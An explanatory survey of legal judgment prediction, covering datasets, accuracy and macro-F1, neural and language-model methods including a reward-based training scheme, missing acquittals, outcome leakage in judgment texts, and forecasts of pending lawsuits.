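# Legal judgment prediction with deontic logic prompts and statute features: the limits of automated reasoning about law

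## What is legal judgment prediction?

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision from a description of the case. A computer system receives a fact description, which is an account of the events, usually the one the judge wrote in the published judgment. It returns a result such as "appeal dismissed" or "theft, six months in prison". Researchers first tried this in the 1950s, using statistics and very few cases. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes early work on US Supreme Court disputes about the right to a lawyer, which coded cases by 26 factual features, fitted a formula to 14 of them and tested it on 14 more. The survey covers 31 datasets in six languages, the largest with millions of cases.

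### What the system outputs

The prediction task depends on what kind of decision the court makes. *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) collects 2,676,075 criminal judgments that China's Supreme People's Court had published online. From each description of the facts, a system must predict the applicable article of the criminal code (from 183), the charge (from 202) and the prison term. *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), a survey of language technology for law, gives the example of a man who stole 8,500 yuan in cash, and clothes worth 574.2 yuan, from a shop in Beijing. The correct output is Article 264 of the Criminal Law, a charge of theft and a prison term of six months. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes predicting the article, charge and sentence as the dominant form of the task in criminal law.

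The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, so the basic task is to predict whether the Court found a violation. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, assembled about 11,500 of its cases. They also tested predicting which of the Convention's 66 articles and protocols the state had violated, which proved much harder. A newer form of the task is to predict the compensation for suffering and humiliation that the Court can award when it finds a violation. No formula fixes the amount. Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, tested systems on this task using 14,575 judgments. Their best system missed by €9,881 on average. Always guessing the median award of the earlier cases missed by €11,006, so the best system reduced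 the error by about a tenth.

For appeals in India and the United States, the output is usually just which way the court rules. *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* (2024) gathers 702,945 Indian cases and labels each appeal as accepted or rejected, with a third label, partly accepted, in one version of the task. That third label covers about 17% of the cases from the Supreme Court of India, but only about 1% of the whole collection, which includes lower courts. For the US Supreme Court, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, predicted whether the Court would affirm or reverse the judgment below, over nearly two centuries of decisions. Their system uses coded information, such as the legal issue, the court the case came from and how each justice has voted before, and reads no narrative. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026),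 in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, studied ordinary lawsuits in 12 US states and used three outcomes: the plaintiff wins, the plaintiff loses, or the parties settle. Settlements make up 34% of their cases, and a task with only "win" and "lose" as outcomes cannot represent them.

Most of these datasets leave out cases that are awkward to label. Xiao and colleagues dropped every case with more than one defendant and every charge with fewer than 30 cases. Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer (2021), in *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, reduced six possible outcomes at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court to two, approval and dismissal, which cut the dataset from over 141,000 judgments to about 85,000. They had good reason to do so, because some appeals fail on formal grounds that the fact description never mentions, so no system could infer the result from it. Still, scores on such data measure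 performance only on the cases that were kept.

### Statutes, precedents and prompts

A statute is a written law that a legislature has enacted. It typically sets conditions and attaches a consequence to them. A precedent is an earlier court decision that bears on a later case. Some precedents bind the later court, and others are only persuasive.

Legal systems differ in how they combine statutes and earlier decisions. In civil-law countries such as China, France and Germany, judges look first to legislation for the governing rule, then apply or interpret it on the facts. In common-law countries such as the United States, the United Kingdom and India, judges also follow a statute whose text is clear, but if they doubt whether or how it applies, they look for a similar earlier case to guide them. This outline, from Cui and colleagues, is simplified, since the two traditions operate side by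 side in places such as Louisiana, Quebec and Scotland. It still helps explain why the task takes different forms. Zhong and colleagues call judgment prediction especially important in civil-law systems, because there the result follows from the facts and the statutory articles. In the Chinese form of the task, the article is part of the answer, whereas a prediction of "affirm" or "reverse" does not identify a rule.

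Most systems built before 2020 were classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to pick one outcome from a fixed list. Many newer ones use a large language model (language model for short), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text that responds to written instructions. The prompt is the instructions and material given to the model for one task. The prompt in *NyayaRAG* (2025), a project on Indian appeals, is typical. It tells the model to act as a legal expert, supplies a summary of the case together with statutes, precedents or both, and asks it to decide "whether the appeal should be accepted (1) or rejected (0)". It also includes worked examples and requires an explanation after the number.

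### Who would use a prediction

Lawyers have long predicted how cases will end, and others involved in civil lawsuits also rely on forecasts. According to Lera and colleagues, plaintiffs use them to decide whether to file, defendants to weigh settlement offers, lawyers to advise on motions, insurers to set money aside, and litigation funders (investors who pay for a lawsuit in return for a share of the proceeds) to price claims. Most of this forecasting is informal. The evidence Lera and colleagues review suggests that litigants and their lawyers are overconfident.

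Niklaus and colleagues suggest that judges and clerks could also use predictions to review or prioritise cases. The appeal is clearest in courts with large backlogs. Nair and Anish (2026), in *Vichara*, cite Indian government data from March 2025 showing more than 51 million pending cases, about 45.5 million of them in the district and subordinate courts. Chalkidis and colleagues also propose scholars and human rights organisations as users, who could examine whether a court's decisions correlate with facts that ought not to matter.

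Most lists of who could benefit from legal judgment prediction also include ordinary people, but the research suits them poorly. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal advice to laypeople in China, points out that prediction methods generally assume a professionally written description of the case, whereas people asking for help tend to leave out things a lawyer would know to mention. Litigants also need a prediction before their case is decided, but a fact description from a finished judgment can contain leakage, information that exists only because the case was already decided.

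### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the system's output matches the court's decision. It can be very misleading when one outcome is common. If a court dismisses 80 of 100 appeals, a system that always outputs "dismissed" without reading them is 80% accurate.

Macro-F1 exposes this trick. It starts from two quantities for each outcome. Precision is the share of the system's predictions of that outcome that are correct, and recall is the share of the cases with that outcome that the system found. The F1 score combines them:

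F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "dismissed", the system's precision is 80/100 = 0.8 and its recall is 1, since it correctly predicted every dismissal. The F1 is 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89. For "allowed", it correctly predicted none of the 20 cases, so the F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the outcomes, (0.89 + 0)/2, or about 0.44, so the 20 allowed appeals count as much as the 80 dismissed ones.

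The Swiss data closely match this example. The court dismissed about 80% of appeals in the German-language test cases, and Niklaus and colleagues report that always predicting "dismissal" scores 80.3 out of 100 for accuracy and 44.5 for macro-F1. Their best system had a lower accuracy on the same cases, 77.1, but a much higher macro-F1, 68.5, because it could pick out some of the appeals that succeed, which is presumably what an appellant wants to know.

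The gap is wider when there are many possible outcomes. In the Chinese data, ten charges cover 79% of the cases. Xiao and colleagues trained a neural network that predicted the right charge 97.6% of the time, but its average recall across all charges was only 21.4% because it missed most of the rare ones. An older, simpler method had a lower accuracy of 94.0% but an average recall of 56.2%. Macro-averaged scores are also biased, because they give a charge with a few dozen cases the same weight as one with hundreds of thousands. Neither accuracy nor macro-averaged scores reflect how much harm a particular mistake would do.

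### An invented case

It helps to have one small dispute in which every step is visible. The statute and the facts below are invented and belong to no real legal system. The statute has three sentences:

> A landlord must return the deposit within 30 days of the end of the tenancy. The landlord may keep the deposit if the tenant caused damage and the landlord sends the tenant an itemised list of the damage within those 30 days. A landlord who breaks the duty to return the deposit must pay the tenant twice the deposit.

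The deposit is 1,000. The tenant caused damage, and the landlord kept the money and sent the itemised list on day 35.

The landlord may keep the deposit only if two statutory conditions, called elements, are met. The tenant must have caused damage, which the facts show, and the landlord must send a list within 30 days. The landlord sent the list five days late, so the permission never arose. The landlord therefore still had a duty to return 1,000 by day 30, and broke it. Under the last sentence of the statute, the landlord owes 2,000.

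A researcher could pose this dispute in any of the forms above. In the Chinese form, a model would predict the provision, the type of breach and the amount, while in the Indian form it would predict only whether the tenant's claim succeeds. The statute contains a duty, a permission and a penalty for breach. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, was designed to express such content.

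### Three questions about one case

A system that answers "2,000" in the deposit case may be answering any of three questions: what the court will decide, what the law requires, or whether the reasons given are sound. These questions are easy to confuse because in a simple case one answer seems to settle all three.

A court's decision can differ from what the law requires. A judge who finds a five-day delay trivial, and who has seen photographs of the damage, might order the landlord to return only 1,000, even though the law requires 2,000. If judges in that court often do so, a good predictor should output 1,000. A system could also arrive at the legally correct 2,000 by wrongly reasoning that the tenant caused no damage.

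Real judges do depart from the rule in this way. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the defendant had expressed regret or ridiculed the tribunal, and whether the precedent in the file favoured upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant's attitude was legally irrelevant, but the judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent little weight. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, followed the precedent and disregarded the defendant's attitude, much as law students had done in the same experiment. So a system could predict these judges' votes poorly because it applied the law correctly. Posner and Saran do not conclude that the model was the better judge, and they leave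 open whether a good judge sometimes bends a rule that leads to a bad result.

Some theorists would deny that these are two separate questions, because they think law simply is a prediction of what courts will do. Lera and colleagues trace this idea to the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing in 1897. It suits a client who wants to know whether to sue, but it is less useful to the judge, who cannot decide the deposit case by forecasting her own ruling. The two questions also differ when the European Court of Human Rights makes awards. The Court may award a large sum, a small one or nothing, and no formula or calculation rule fixes the right amount in advance.

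*A Survey of Large Language Models for Law* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates judgment prediction from statutory reasoning. Tests of judgment prediction usually compare a system's output with labels from past judgments, while tests of statutory reasoning may supply a rule and check how the system combines its conditions and exceptions. A high score on judgment prediction does not establish that a system can reason about statutes, because the system may have picked up the style of the documents or patterns in the dataset.

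A model's explanations need to be tested separately from its predictions. Nair and Anish had four language models predict and explain the outcomes of Indian appeals, using documents that included the court's own ruling. Three practising advocates then rated 25 explanations from each model for clarity, usefulness and how well they linked the facts to the outcome. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was the best at both predicting and explaining. Mistral-7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, was the weakest at predicting outcomes, but its explanations ranked second. The sample is small, and an advocate's rating for clarity doesn't show that the reasoning is legally correct.

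## How do neural systems predict an outcome from case text?

A neural text classifier gives each possible outcome a probability. Nobody writes legal rules into it. Instead, training on decided cases adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called weights, until the outcome with the highest probability is usually the one the court reached. Language models work in much the same way, but they write their answer as text instead of choosing from a list.

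### From text to a score

The program first splits the description of how the man stole cash and clothes from a shop in Beijing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so Xiao and colleagues ran a separate program to find the word boundaries before they trained their classifiers on CAIL2018.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that stands for it. Xiao and colleagues used 200 numbers per word for their neural network. They learned the vectors from which words occur near each other, so words with similar uses, such as "stole" and "pocketed", get similar vectors. But each word has the same vector wherever it appears, so "charge" gets the same one whether it refers to a criminal accusation or a phone battery. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, recalculates each token's vector from the tokens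 around it. *When Large Language Models Meet Law* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how legal research moved from fixed word vectors to BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in hidden words, and then to large language models.

The classifier now has one vector per token and needs a single vector for the whole case. Length is a problem here, because BERT can take in only 512 tokens at a time and the facts in a judgment often run much longer. Chalkidis and colleagues got around the limit with a hierarchical version of BERT. It processes each paragraph of the facts separately and produces one vector per paragraph. A second layer then combines them:

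case vector = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Here p₁ is the vector of the first paragraph and w₁ is its share of the total. The network calculates the shares from the paragraphs, so a paragraph about a beating in a police cell can count for more than one about the applicant's address. This model gave the best results of those tested. Cutting off the end of long texts takes less computation, but it risks losing a confession or a settlement that the judge mentions in the last lines.

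The final layer turns the case vector into one raw score, z, for each possible outcome, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

P(outcome k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Suppose the scores for the Beijing case are 3 for theft, 1 for robbery and 0 for fraud. The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier outputs theft. During training, the program compares this output with the charge in the judgment and shifts all the weights slightly so that the correct charge would score higher next time. The probabilities always add up to 1. If the list of charges has no entry for "no crime", the classifier always outputs a crime.

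### From word counts to linked predictions

The first systems to predict outcomes from case text did not use neural networks. In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights from the text of its judgments. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) credits them with introducing the text-based form of the task. Their method counted short sequences of words, ignoring where they appeared in the document. A support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, then sorted the cases into violations and non-violations. In 2019, neural models by Chalkidis and colleagues outperformed this approach on every task the team tested.

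CAIL2018, a dataset with its own public competition, brought the same methods to Chinese criminal law on a far larger scale. According to *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018), competitors had about 1.7 million cases for training, and the organisers collected the last 35,922 test documents only after the teams had fixed their final models. *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (2019) reports that the entries passed 95% on both charges and articles, while prison terms remained the bottleneck. That 95% is micro-F1, which counts every case equally, so rare charges have little effect on it.

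Separate classifiers for article, charge and sentence can contradict each other, for example by pairing the article on theft with a charge of fraud. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Legal Judgment Prediction via Topological Learning*, linked the tasks in order of dependence. If F is the fact description, a the article, c the charge and s the sentence, the order looks like this:

P(a, c, s | F) = P(a | F) × P(c | F, a) × P(s | F, a, c)

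The system first predicts the article from the facts, then the charge from the facts and the article, and finally the sentence from all three. The probability formula is true in any order, so this order is a design choice. The part of the network that predicts the charge receives the result for the article, much as a judge in a civil-law court moves from provision to offence to punishment.

The model, called TopJudge, beat its baselines on every task in the original experiments. However, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) retested it in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, using prison terms from CAIL2018 grouped into ten intervals. TopJudge predicted the right interval in 35.7% of cases, compared with 42.1% for a support vector machine that only weighs words. In any such chain, a wrong article can cause errors in the charge and the term.

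### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model can predict a judgment without any training on the task. The prompt in *MultiJustice* (2025), a Chinese dataset of cases with several defendants or charges, instructs the model to simulate a judge, predict the charges from the facts and answer in a fixed format without explanation. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested ten recent models on 110 US Supreme Court cases in which one justice had written a dissent. Given only the facts and a yes-or-no legal question, the models sided with the Court 91% of the time on average. This figure may overstate their ability to predict outcomes, because the cases date from before July 2025 and the models may have read the decisions during training.

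Prison terms are harder to predict. Chen and colleagues tested several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on CAIL2018. The version with 8 billion weights picked the right interval in 11.4% of cases when it answered directly and 20.6% when it reasoned first. A version with 235 billion weights reached 38.1%, still below the 42.1% of the older word-weighing program. On a second collection of Chinese cases, the large model scored 37.3% and the older program fell to 33.2%, probably because it had learned habits of wording specific to CAIL2018.

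Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task, which here are fact descriptions paired with the court's decisions. It raised the small Qwen3 model's score on CAIL2018 to 41.8%. That was higher than the score of the prompted model almost thirty times its size, but no better than that of the word-weighing program.

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores rather than example answers. The model writes a response, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. This suits judgments because the score can reward separate parts of an answer. Chen and colleagues gave 80% of the reward for the right interval and 20% for identifying the factors relevant to the sentence, which a second language model graded. They also let the model look up sentencing guidelines and other legal sources as it reasoned. The model reached 46.2% accuracy, the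 highest in their comparison.

### Juris Policy Optimization

*JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) introduces Juris Policy Optimization, a training method that applies rewards to the whole chain from facts to sentence. The researchers built a new dataset from Chinese judgments of 2024 to 2026, each with a single defendant, and used 239,515 cases for fine-tuning, 9,691 for reinforcement learning and 20,396 for testing.

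Judgment datasets record outcomes but rarely the reasoning in a usable form. In the first stage, therefore, a larger "teacher" model receives each case together with the court's decision and writes out four steps: the key facts, the articles that apply, the charge and the sentence. The smaller model learns to produce these steps and the decision from the facts alone. In the second stage, reinforcement learning uses a reward with three parts:

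R = 0.75 × R_legal + 0.0625 × R_structure + 0.1875 × R_consistency

The legal part scores the final answer. For articles and charges it multiplies precision by recall, so a model that cites two articles when the court applied only one of them gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. For the sentence it gives partial credit according to the relative error:

R_sentence = exp(−ξ × |predicted term − actual term| / actual term)

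The constant ξ sets how severe the scoring is, and Kang and colleagues use 3 in testing. In one of their cases, a man pushed his neighbour during a quarrel and broke the neighbour's leg. The court gave him 12 months and the model predicted 10, so the score is exp(−3 × 2/12), or about 0.61.

The structure part checks that all four steps are present and not trivially short. The consistency part averages three checks on the links between the steps. The first uses a simple statistical model to estimate how probable the cited articles are, given the words in the facts. The second uses a table built from the training data to check whether the cited articles support the charge. The third gives the predicted sentence a higher score the closer it is to the usual range for that charge. None of these checks tests whether the facts satisfy the elements of the offence, and Kang and colleagues describe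 them as proxies. The third check also penalises a model for predicting an unusual sentence in a case that deserves one.

They trained five open models this way. The results on CAIL2018 for one of them, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, are typical:

| Training | Articles (F1) | Charges (F1) | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.584 | 0.539 | 0.194 |
| Fine-tuning on the four steps | 0.865 | 0.842 | 0.399 |
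| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.521 |

Most of the gain in predicting articles and charges comes from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning matters more for predicting the sentence, and its effect depends on what is rewarded. On the new dataset, a smaller model with 3 billion weights reached a sentence score of 0.454 with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only outcomes, and 0.536 with the full method. Removing the consistency reward from the full method lowered the score to 0.481. Two much larger models that were only prompted, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, scored 0.512 and 0.489. Both have since had successors, but the comparison shows that a small model trained for this task can match a large one that is only prompted, at a fraction of the running cost.

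The comparison with older systems is less reliable. Kang and colleagues average F1 over cases, while most earlier work averages over charges, as macro-F1 does. They say they switched to the usual average to compare their method with earlier ones, the best of which scored 0.833 on article prediction. But their own models' reported scores are identical to three decimals under both averages, which is very unlikely if the scores had been recalculated.

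The evidence on reasoning is better than usual for this field. Three legal experts judged each step of the reasoning in 800 cases without knowing which system had written it. They accepted 81% of the statutory analyses and 70% of the sentencing steps from the fully trained model, compared with 66% and 47% after fine-tuning alone. In another test, lawyers changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases. The fully trained model changed its answer in the legally expected direction 83% of the time, compared with 61% after fine-tuning alone. Its figure was only 60% when the teacher was free to start from the verdict and justify it backwards.

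The method performs worse on cases unlike those it was trained on. In cases with several defendants, the F1 for charges fell from 0.928 to 0.724 and the sentence score from 0.551 to 0.351, because training had never required the model to identify which defendant did what.

### Why prison terms are harder than charges

A sentence score of 0.551 corresponds to missing every term by about 20%. The median term in the new dataset is 7 months, so the error in a typical case would be about six weeks. Real errors vary in size, and a quarter of the mistakes that Kang and colleagues analysed had the right charge but a sentence in the wrong band. Chen and colleagues' best system chose the wrong interval more often than the right one, and its macro-F1 was 28.8 out of 100.

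Predicting a sentence is difficult partly because the deciding information is often missing from both the facts and the criminal code. Chen and colleagues describe a man named Deng who obtained 50,000 yuan by pretending to own some timber. The article on fraud allows up to three years in prison if the amount is "large" and three to ten years if it is "huge". The High Court of Hunan Province sets the threshold between the two, and 50,000 yuan is huge under its rules. Deng had confessed, repaid the victim and obtained his forgiveness, so the court gave him three years, the bottom of the range. An earlier system cited the correct article but missed the provincial threshold, and recommended one to two years.

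Judges' discretion also makes prison terms hard to predict. *Agents on the Bench* (2024), which has several language models deliberate on a case, notes that judges have little room in choosing the article and charge, whereas the code typically gives a range for the punishment. *RLJP* (2025), a system that adds logical rules to a language model, also scored lowest on prison terms and suggests judges' subjective assessments as a cause. If two judges would give 8 and 11 months on identical facts, no system can be right about both. This limits accuracy, but a dataset with one judgment per case can't show by how much.

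Scoring the predictions is also difficult. If sentences are grouped into intervals such as six to nine months and nine to twelve months, predicting eight months for a nine-and-a-half-month sentence counts as wrong, while predicting eleven years for a twenty-year sentence counts as right because both fall in the same interval. Relative error treats long sentences more sensibly but penalizes small errors on short ones heavily, so predicting three months for a two-month sentence scores only 0.22.

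Some researchers respond by simplifying the task. *Dependency Learning for Legal Judgment Prediction with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2021) drops the length of the term because it varies so much between crimes, and keeps three types of penalty: fixed-term imprisonment, life imprisonment and death. The labels are cleaner, but a defendant charged with theft already knows which of the three to expect. Chen and colleagues keep the length but remove death sentences, life sentences and terms of zero. JPO's reward formula cannot handle a term of zero either, because it divides by the actual term.

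### Cases without a conviction

Datasets of criminal judgments contain almost no acquittals. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the acquittal rate in China's public prosecutions has stayed below 0.1% since 2010. Prosecutors drop most weak cases before trial. A model trained on the remaining judgments learns to identify which crime a defendant committed, but not to determine whether the defendant is guilty.

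Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Beyond Guilt*. Their benchmark, LJPIV (Legal Judgment Prediction with Innocent Verdicts), follows a three-step test that courts in Germany, Japan and China use. The conduct must match the elements of the offence, there must be no justification such as self-defence, and the defendant must be someone who can be held responsible, unlike, say, a young child. Because real acquittals were scarce, they took convictions from three existing datasets and had a language model rewrite half of them to fail one of the steps. In an illegal logging case, the model cut the volume of timber to 3 cubic metres, below the 10 at which the crime begins. Five legal annotators checked samples of the rewritten cases and corrected them over five rounds.

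DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal model trained on convictions, predicted the right charge in 61% of the guilty cases but identified none of the innocent ones. It predicted a theft charge for a boy under 16 and an assault charge for a man who had defended himself against a knife attack. Two other legal models did worse overall, and general-purpose models with no special legal training did about as well as DISC-LawLLM.

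Asking Qwen2, a general-purpose model, about the three steps as separate questions in the prompt raised its accuracy from 29.8% to 50.7%. Fine-tuning on only 1,120 cases, half of them innocent, raised it to 82.7%, and fine-tuning on the three questions raised it to 87.0%. These test cases came from the same source as the training cases. On cases from the two other datasets, accuracy fell to 68.0% and 56.3%. Half of the cases in each test are innocent, so a program that always answered "innocent" would score 50%. The model often got the charge wrong, as its macro-F1 scores of 23.5 and 20.2 out of 100 show. A language model wrote the decisive facts in the innocent cases, so the fine-tuned model may partly have learned to spot such insertions. The innocent cases also don't include defendants acquitted for lack of evidence.

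Lu and colleagues used real cases from an earlier stage, when prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. Their benchmark has 4,630 published Chinese decisions covering 190 charges. A system must predict one of four results: the prosecutor brings charges, drops the case for lack of evidence, finds that the law excludes liability, or finds a crime but waives punishment. Legal experts removed phrases that gave the result away, such as a remark that the evidence was sufficient.

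Seven language models, prompted but not trained on the task, averaged a macro-F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.71 on CAIL2018 charges, even though CAIL2018 has more than 200 possible charges. They recognised prosecutions well, with an average F1 of 0.90, but averaged 0.42 on cases where the law excluded liability and 0.39 on waived punishment. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.56 and 0.58 on those two outcomes. Adding definitions of the four outcomes, or one example of each, to the prompt helped most models a little. The benchmark is also biased, because Chinese prosecutors publish far fewer decisions to drop a case than to bring one.

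Lu and colleagues also tested whether more training on dropped cases would solve the problem. They trained a small Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the correct label. When cases dropped for lack of evidence made up 55% of the training set, the model's recall for that outcome rose from 0.24 to 0.91, but its precision fell from 0.64 to 0.08, so more than nine in ten of those predictions were wrong. The model had learned to predict that outcome more often, but not to recognize when the evidence is insufficient. Lu and colleagues suggest rewarding the reasoning steps instead, as JPO does, but JPO's rewards require a charge and a sentence, and a dropped case has no sentence.

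## Can these systems forecast decisions that have not yet been made?

Almost every system described so far reads a text written after the decision, which is too late to help a litigant. Some systems use only material from before the decision, but they are right much less often than scores on finished judgments suggest, and they are very reliable for only a small share of cases.

### Three tasks called prediction

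*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2023) separates three tasks that researchers had all called prediction. Outcome identification means finding the decision in the full text of a judgment, which includes the passage that states it. Outcome-based categorisation means sorting judgments by their result after removing the verdict and any reference to it. Outcome forecasting means working out what a court will decide from information available before it decided.

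The deposit case can illustrate all three. Suppose that before the hearing the landlord insists he posted the list of damage on time.

| Task | What the system would read in the deposit case |
|---|---|
| Outcome identification | The whole judgment, including "the landlord must pay the tenant 2,000" |
| Outcome-based categorisation | The judge's account of the facts, including "the landlord sent the list on day 35" |
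| Forecasting | The tenant's claim form ("the list was sent on day 35") and the landlord's reply ("I posted it on day 28") |

In the second row, the judge has already decided whom to believe and only the rule remains to be applied, while in the third row nobody has yet decided whom to believe. By these definitions, the scores on CAIL2018 and the other collections of criminal judgments measure categorisation.

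### How the judge's facts reveal the result

Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain why the facts in a judgment differ substantially from what the parties knew beforehand. Each side tells its own story and revises it in response to the other, and witnesses may say something different at the hearing from what they said earlier. The court then chooses between the versions and reports only the facts that matter under the rule it considers relevant. A judge who rejects a claim because it arrived too late may write mostly about dates, and a classifier can learn that judgments full of dates tend to be rejections.

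The European Court of Human Rights publishes a summary of some complaints soon after it receives them, long before it decides. In 2021 Medvedeva and colleagues compared models that used these early summaries with models that used the facts from the final judgments. The best model, a hierarchical version of BERT, had an F1 of 0.92 on the final judgments and 0.64 on the early summaries. Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues point out in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) that early documents may also lack information that legitimately influenced the judgment.

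Medvedeva and McBride then checked how common the problem was by reviewing 171 English-language papers, published between 2014 and August 2023, that set out to predict court decisions. Only 12, about 7%, used data suitable for predicting a future decision, and only seven of those used text. Three more might have qualified, but their data was private. The 12 suitable papers reported scores between 56% and 79%, while many of the others reported more than 90%. The 7% partly reflects which data is easy to get, since 78 of the 171 papers studied Chinese courts, which publish millions of judgments.

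Medvedeva and McBride accept that a system may learn from finished judgments, as long as researchers test it on material that existed before the decision. They suggest that the safest test is to collect pending cases, record the system's forecasts and wait for the court to rule.

### Removing the phrases that give results away

Documents from before the decision are often unavailable, so Watson and colleagues asked whether researchers could clean finished judgments and use those instead. They used decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One judgment often resolves several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, so they predicted whether each claim would end in a win, a loss or another result, such as an order to submit more evidence. Their data covers 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments.

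For each claim, the system read a few words naming it and a short summary of the facts, which a language model had written from the judgment. The summaries came from *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), which calls its task prediction because explicit information about the outcome was deliberately left out.

Some information about the outcomes remained in the texts. Two doctoral students in employment law read the same short texts for 1,128 test claims, predicted each result and noted whether the text gave it away. At least one of them found that the text revealed the result in 289 claims (25.6%). For example, a summary might mention that the tribunal had struck out the claim. Nearly all the trained classifiers scored higher on these claims than on the rest.

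To find the phrases responsible, Watson and colleagues examined a simple classifier that gives a weight to each of 5,000 three-word sequences. DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, labelled 200 of these as leakage without seeing the weights. They include "sought to amend" and "respondents failed to". Some of the flagged phrases had very large weights: "claimant failed to" pointed to a loss, and "unauthorised deduction from" pointed to a win. The researchers then removed phrases in different ways and compared the scores:

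| What the classifier could use | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All phrases in training, but no flagged phrases in the test | 60.85 |
| No flagged phrases, after retraining | 61.62 |

A classifier using only the 200 phrases outscored the two law students, who scored about 51 with the same short texts. But a classifier without access to those phrases did almost as well as the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that finished judgments are still usable if researchers audit them for leakage.

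This conclusion depends on how well DeepSeek found the leaks. On a sample of 30 phrases, its labels matched a law professor's only 53% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve with two possible labels. The professor and a doctoral candidate agreed on 73%. "Unauthorised deduction from" is also the ordinary name of a claim for unpaid wages, so it may predict a win simply because such claims often succeed. The retrained classifier may still have used leaks that DeepSeek missed.

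Deleting phrases that reveal the outcome also cannot undo the judge's choice of facts. The sentence "The landlord sent the list on day 35" contains no such phrase, but it decides the deposit case.

### Predicting the facts a court will find

Liu and colleagues proposed another approach in 2025, called legal fact prediction. The system reads the evidence that the parties submit and predicts the facts the court will find. A judgment predictor then uses these facts in place of the judge's account, which has not been written yet.

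Suppose such a system reads the evidence in the deposit case and estimates a 60% chance that the court will find the list was late. If the list was late, the invented statute gives the tenant 2,000. If it was on time, she gets nothing. Her chance of winning is therefore:

P(win) = P(late) × P(win | late) + P(on time) × P(win | on time) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

The rule is clear, so all of the uncertainty in the 60% forecast is about the facts. On average the claim is worth 0.6 × 2,000 = 1,200, which helps her judge an offer from the landlord to settle for 1,000. A system that passed on only the more likely finding of fact would predict a certain win and leave out the risk of losing.

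Legal fact prediction has its own limits, since new evidence can emerge at the hearing and the court may decide the case on an issue that neither side raised. Researchers also rarely get access to complete case files, which makes it difficult to train and test these systems on the material they would use in practice.

### Forecasts of pending lawsuits

Court filings are easier to obtain in the United States, where earlier researchers tried to forecast decisions from documents such as the plaintiff's complaint. Medvedeva and McBride list accuracies of 61% and 67% for two such attempts. These documents usually give only one side's version of the case.

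Lera and colleagues built a system that uses the whole court file as it grows. With each new filing or court order, it forecasts again whether the plaintiff will win, lose or settle. Their data covers 102,721 lawsuits with 835,190 filings and orders. They took three precautions to keep later information out. They removed the document that records the final result and everything filed on or after its date. When the system compares a lawsuit with similar ones, or looks up the record of a judge or law firm, it uses only cases that ended before the lawsuit began. They trained the system on the 80% of cases that started earliest and tested it on the rest.

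For each forecast, a language model first answers a fixed set of questions about each document, such as what the plaintiff is asking for. Another program converts the text of the file so far into vectors, finds the earlier cases with the most similar vectors, and calculates how often plaintiffs won them. A standard statistical method combines these results with basic information about the case, using 98 features in total. The win rates in similar cases were the most important features, while the identities of the judge and the law firms added little.

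The system correctly forecast the result for 61% of documents. Always guessing settlement, the most common result in the test set, would have been right for 45%. Much of the improvement came from basic information such as the area of law, the type of parties and the stage of the case, which gave 58% accuracy on its own.

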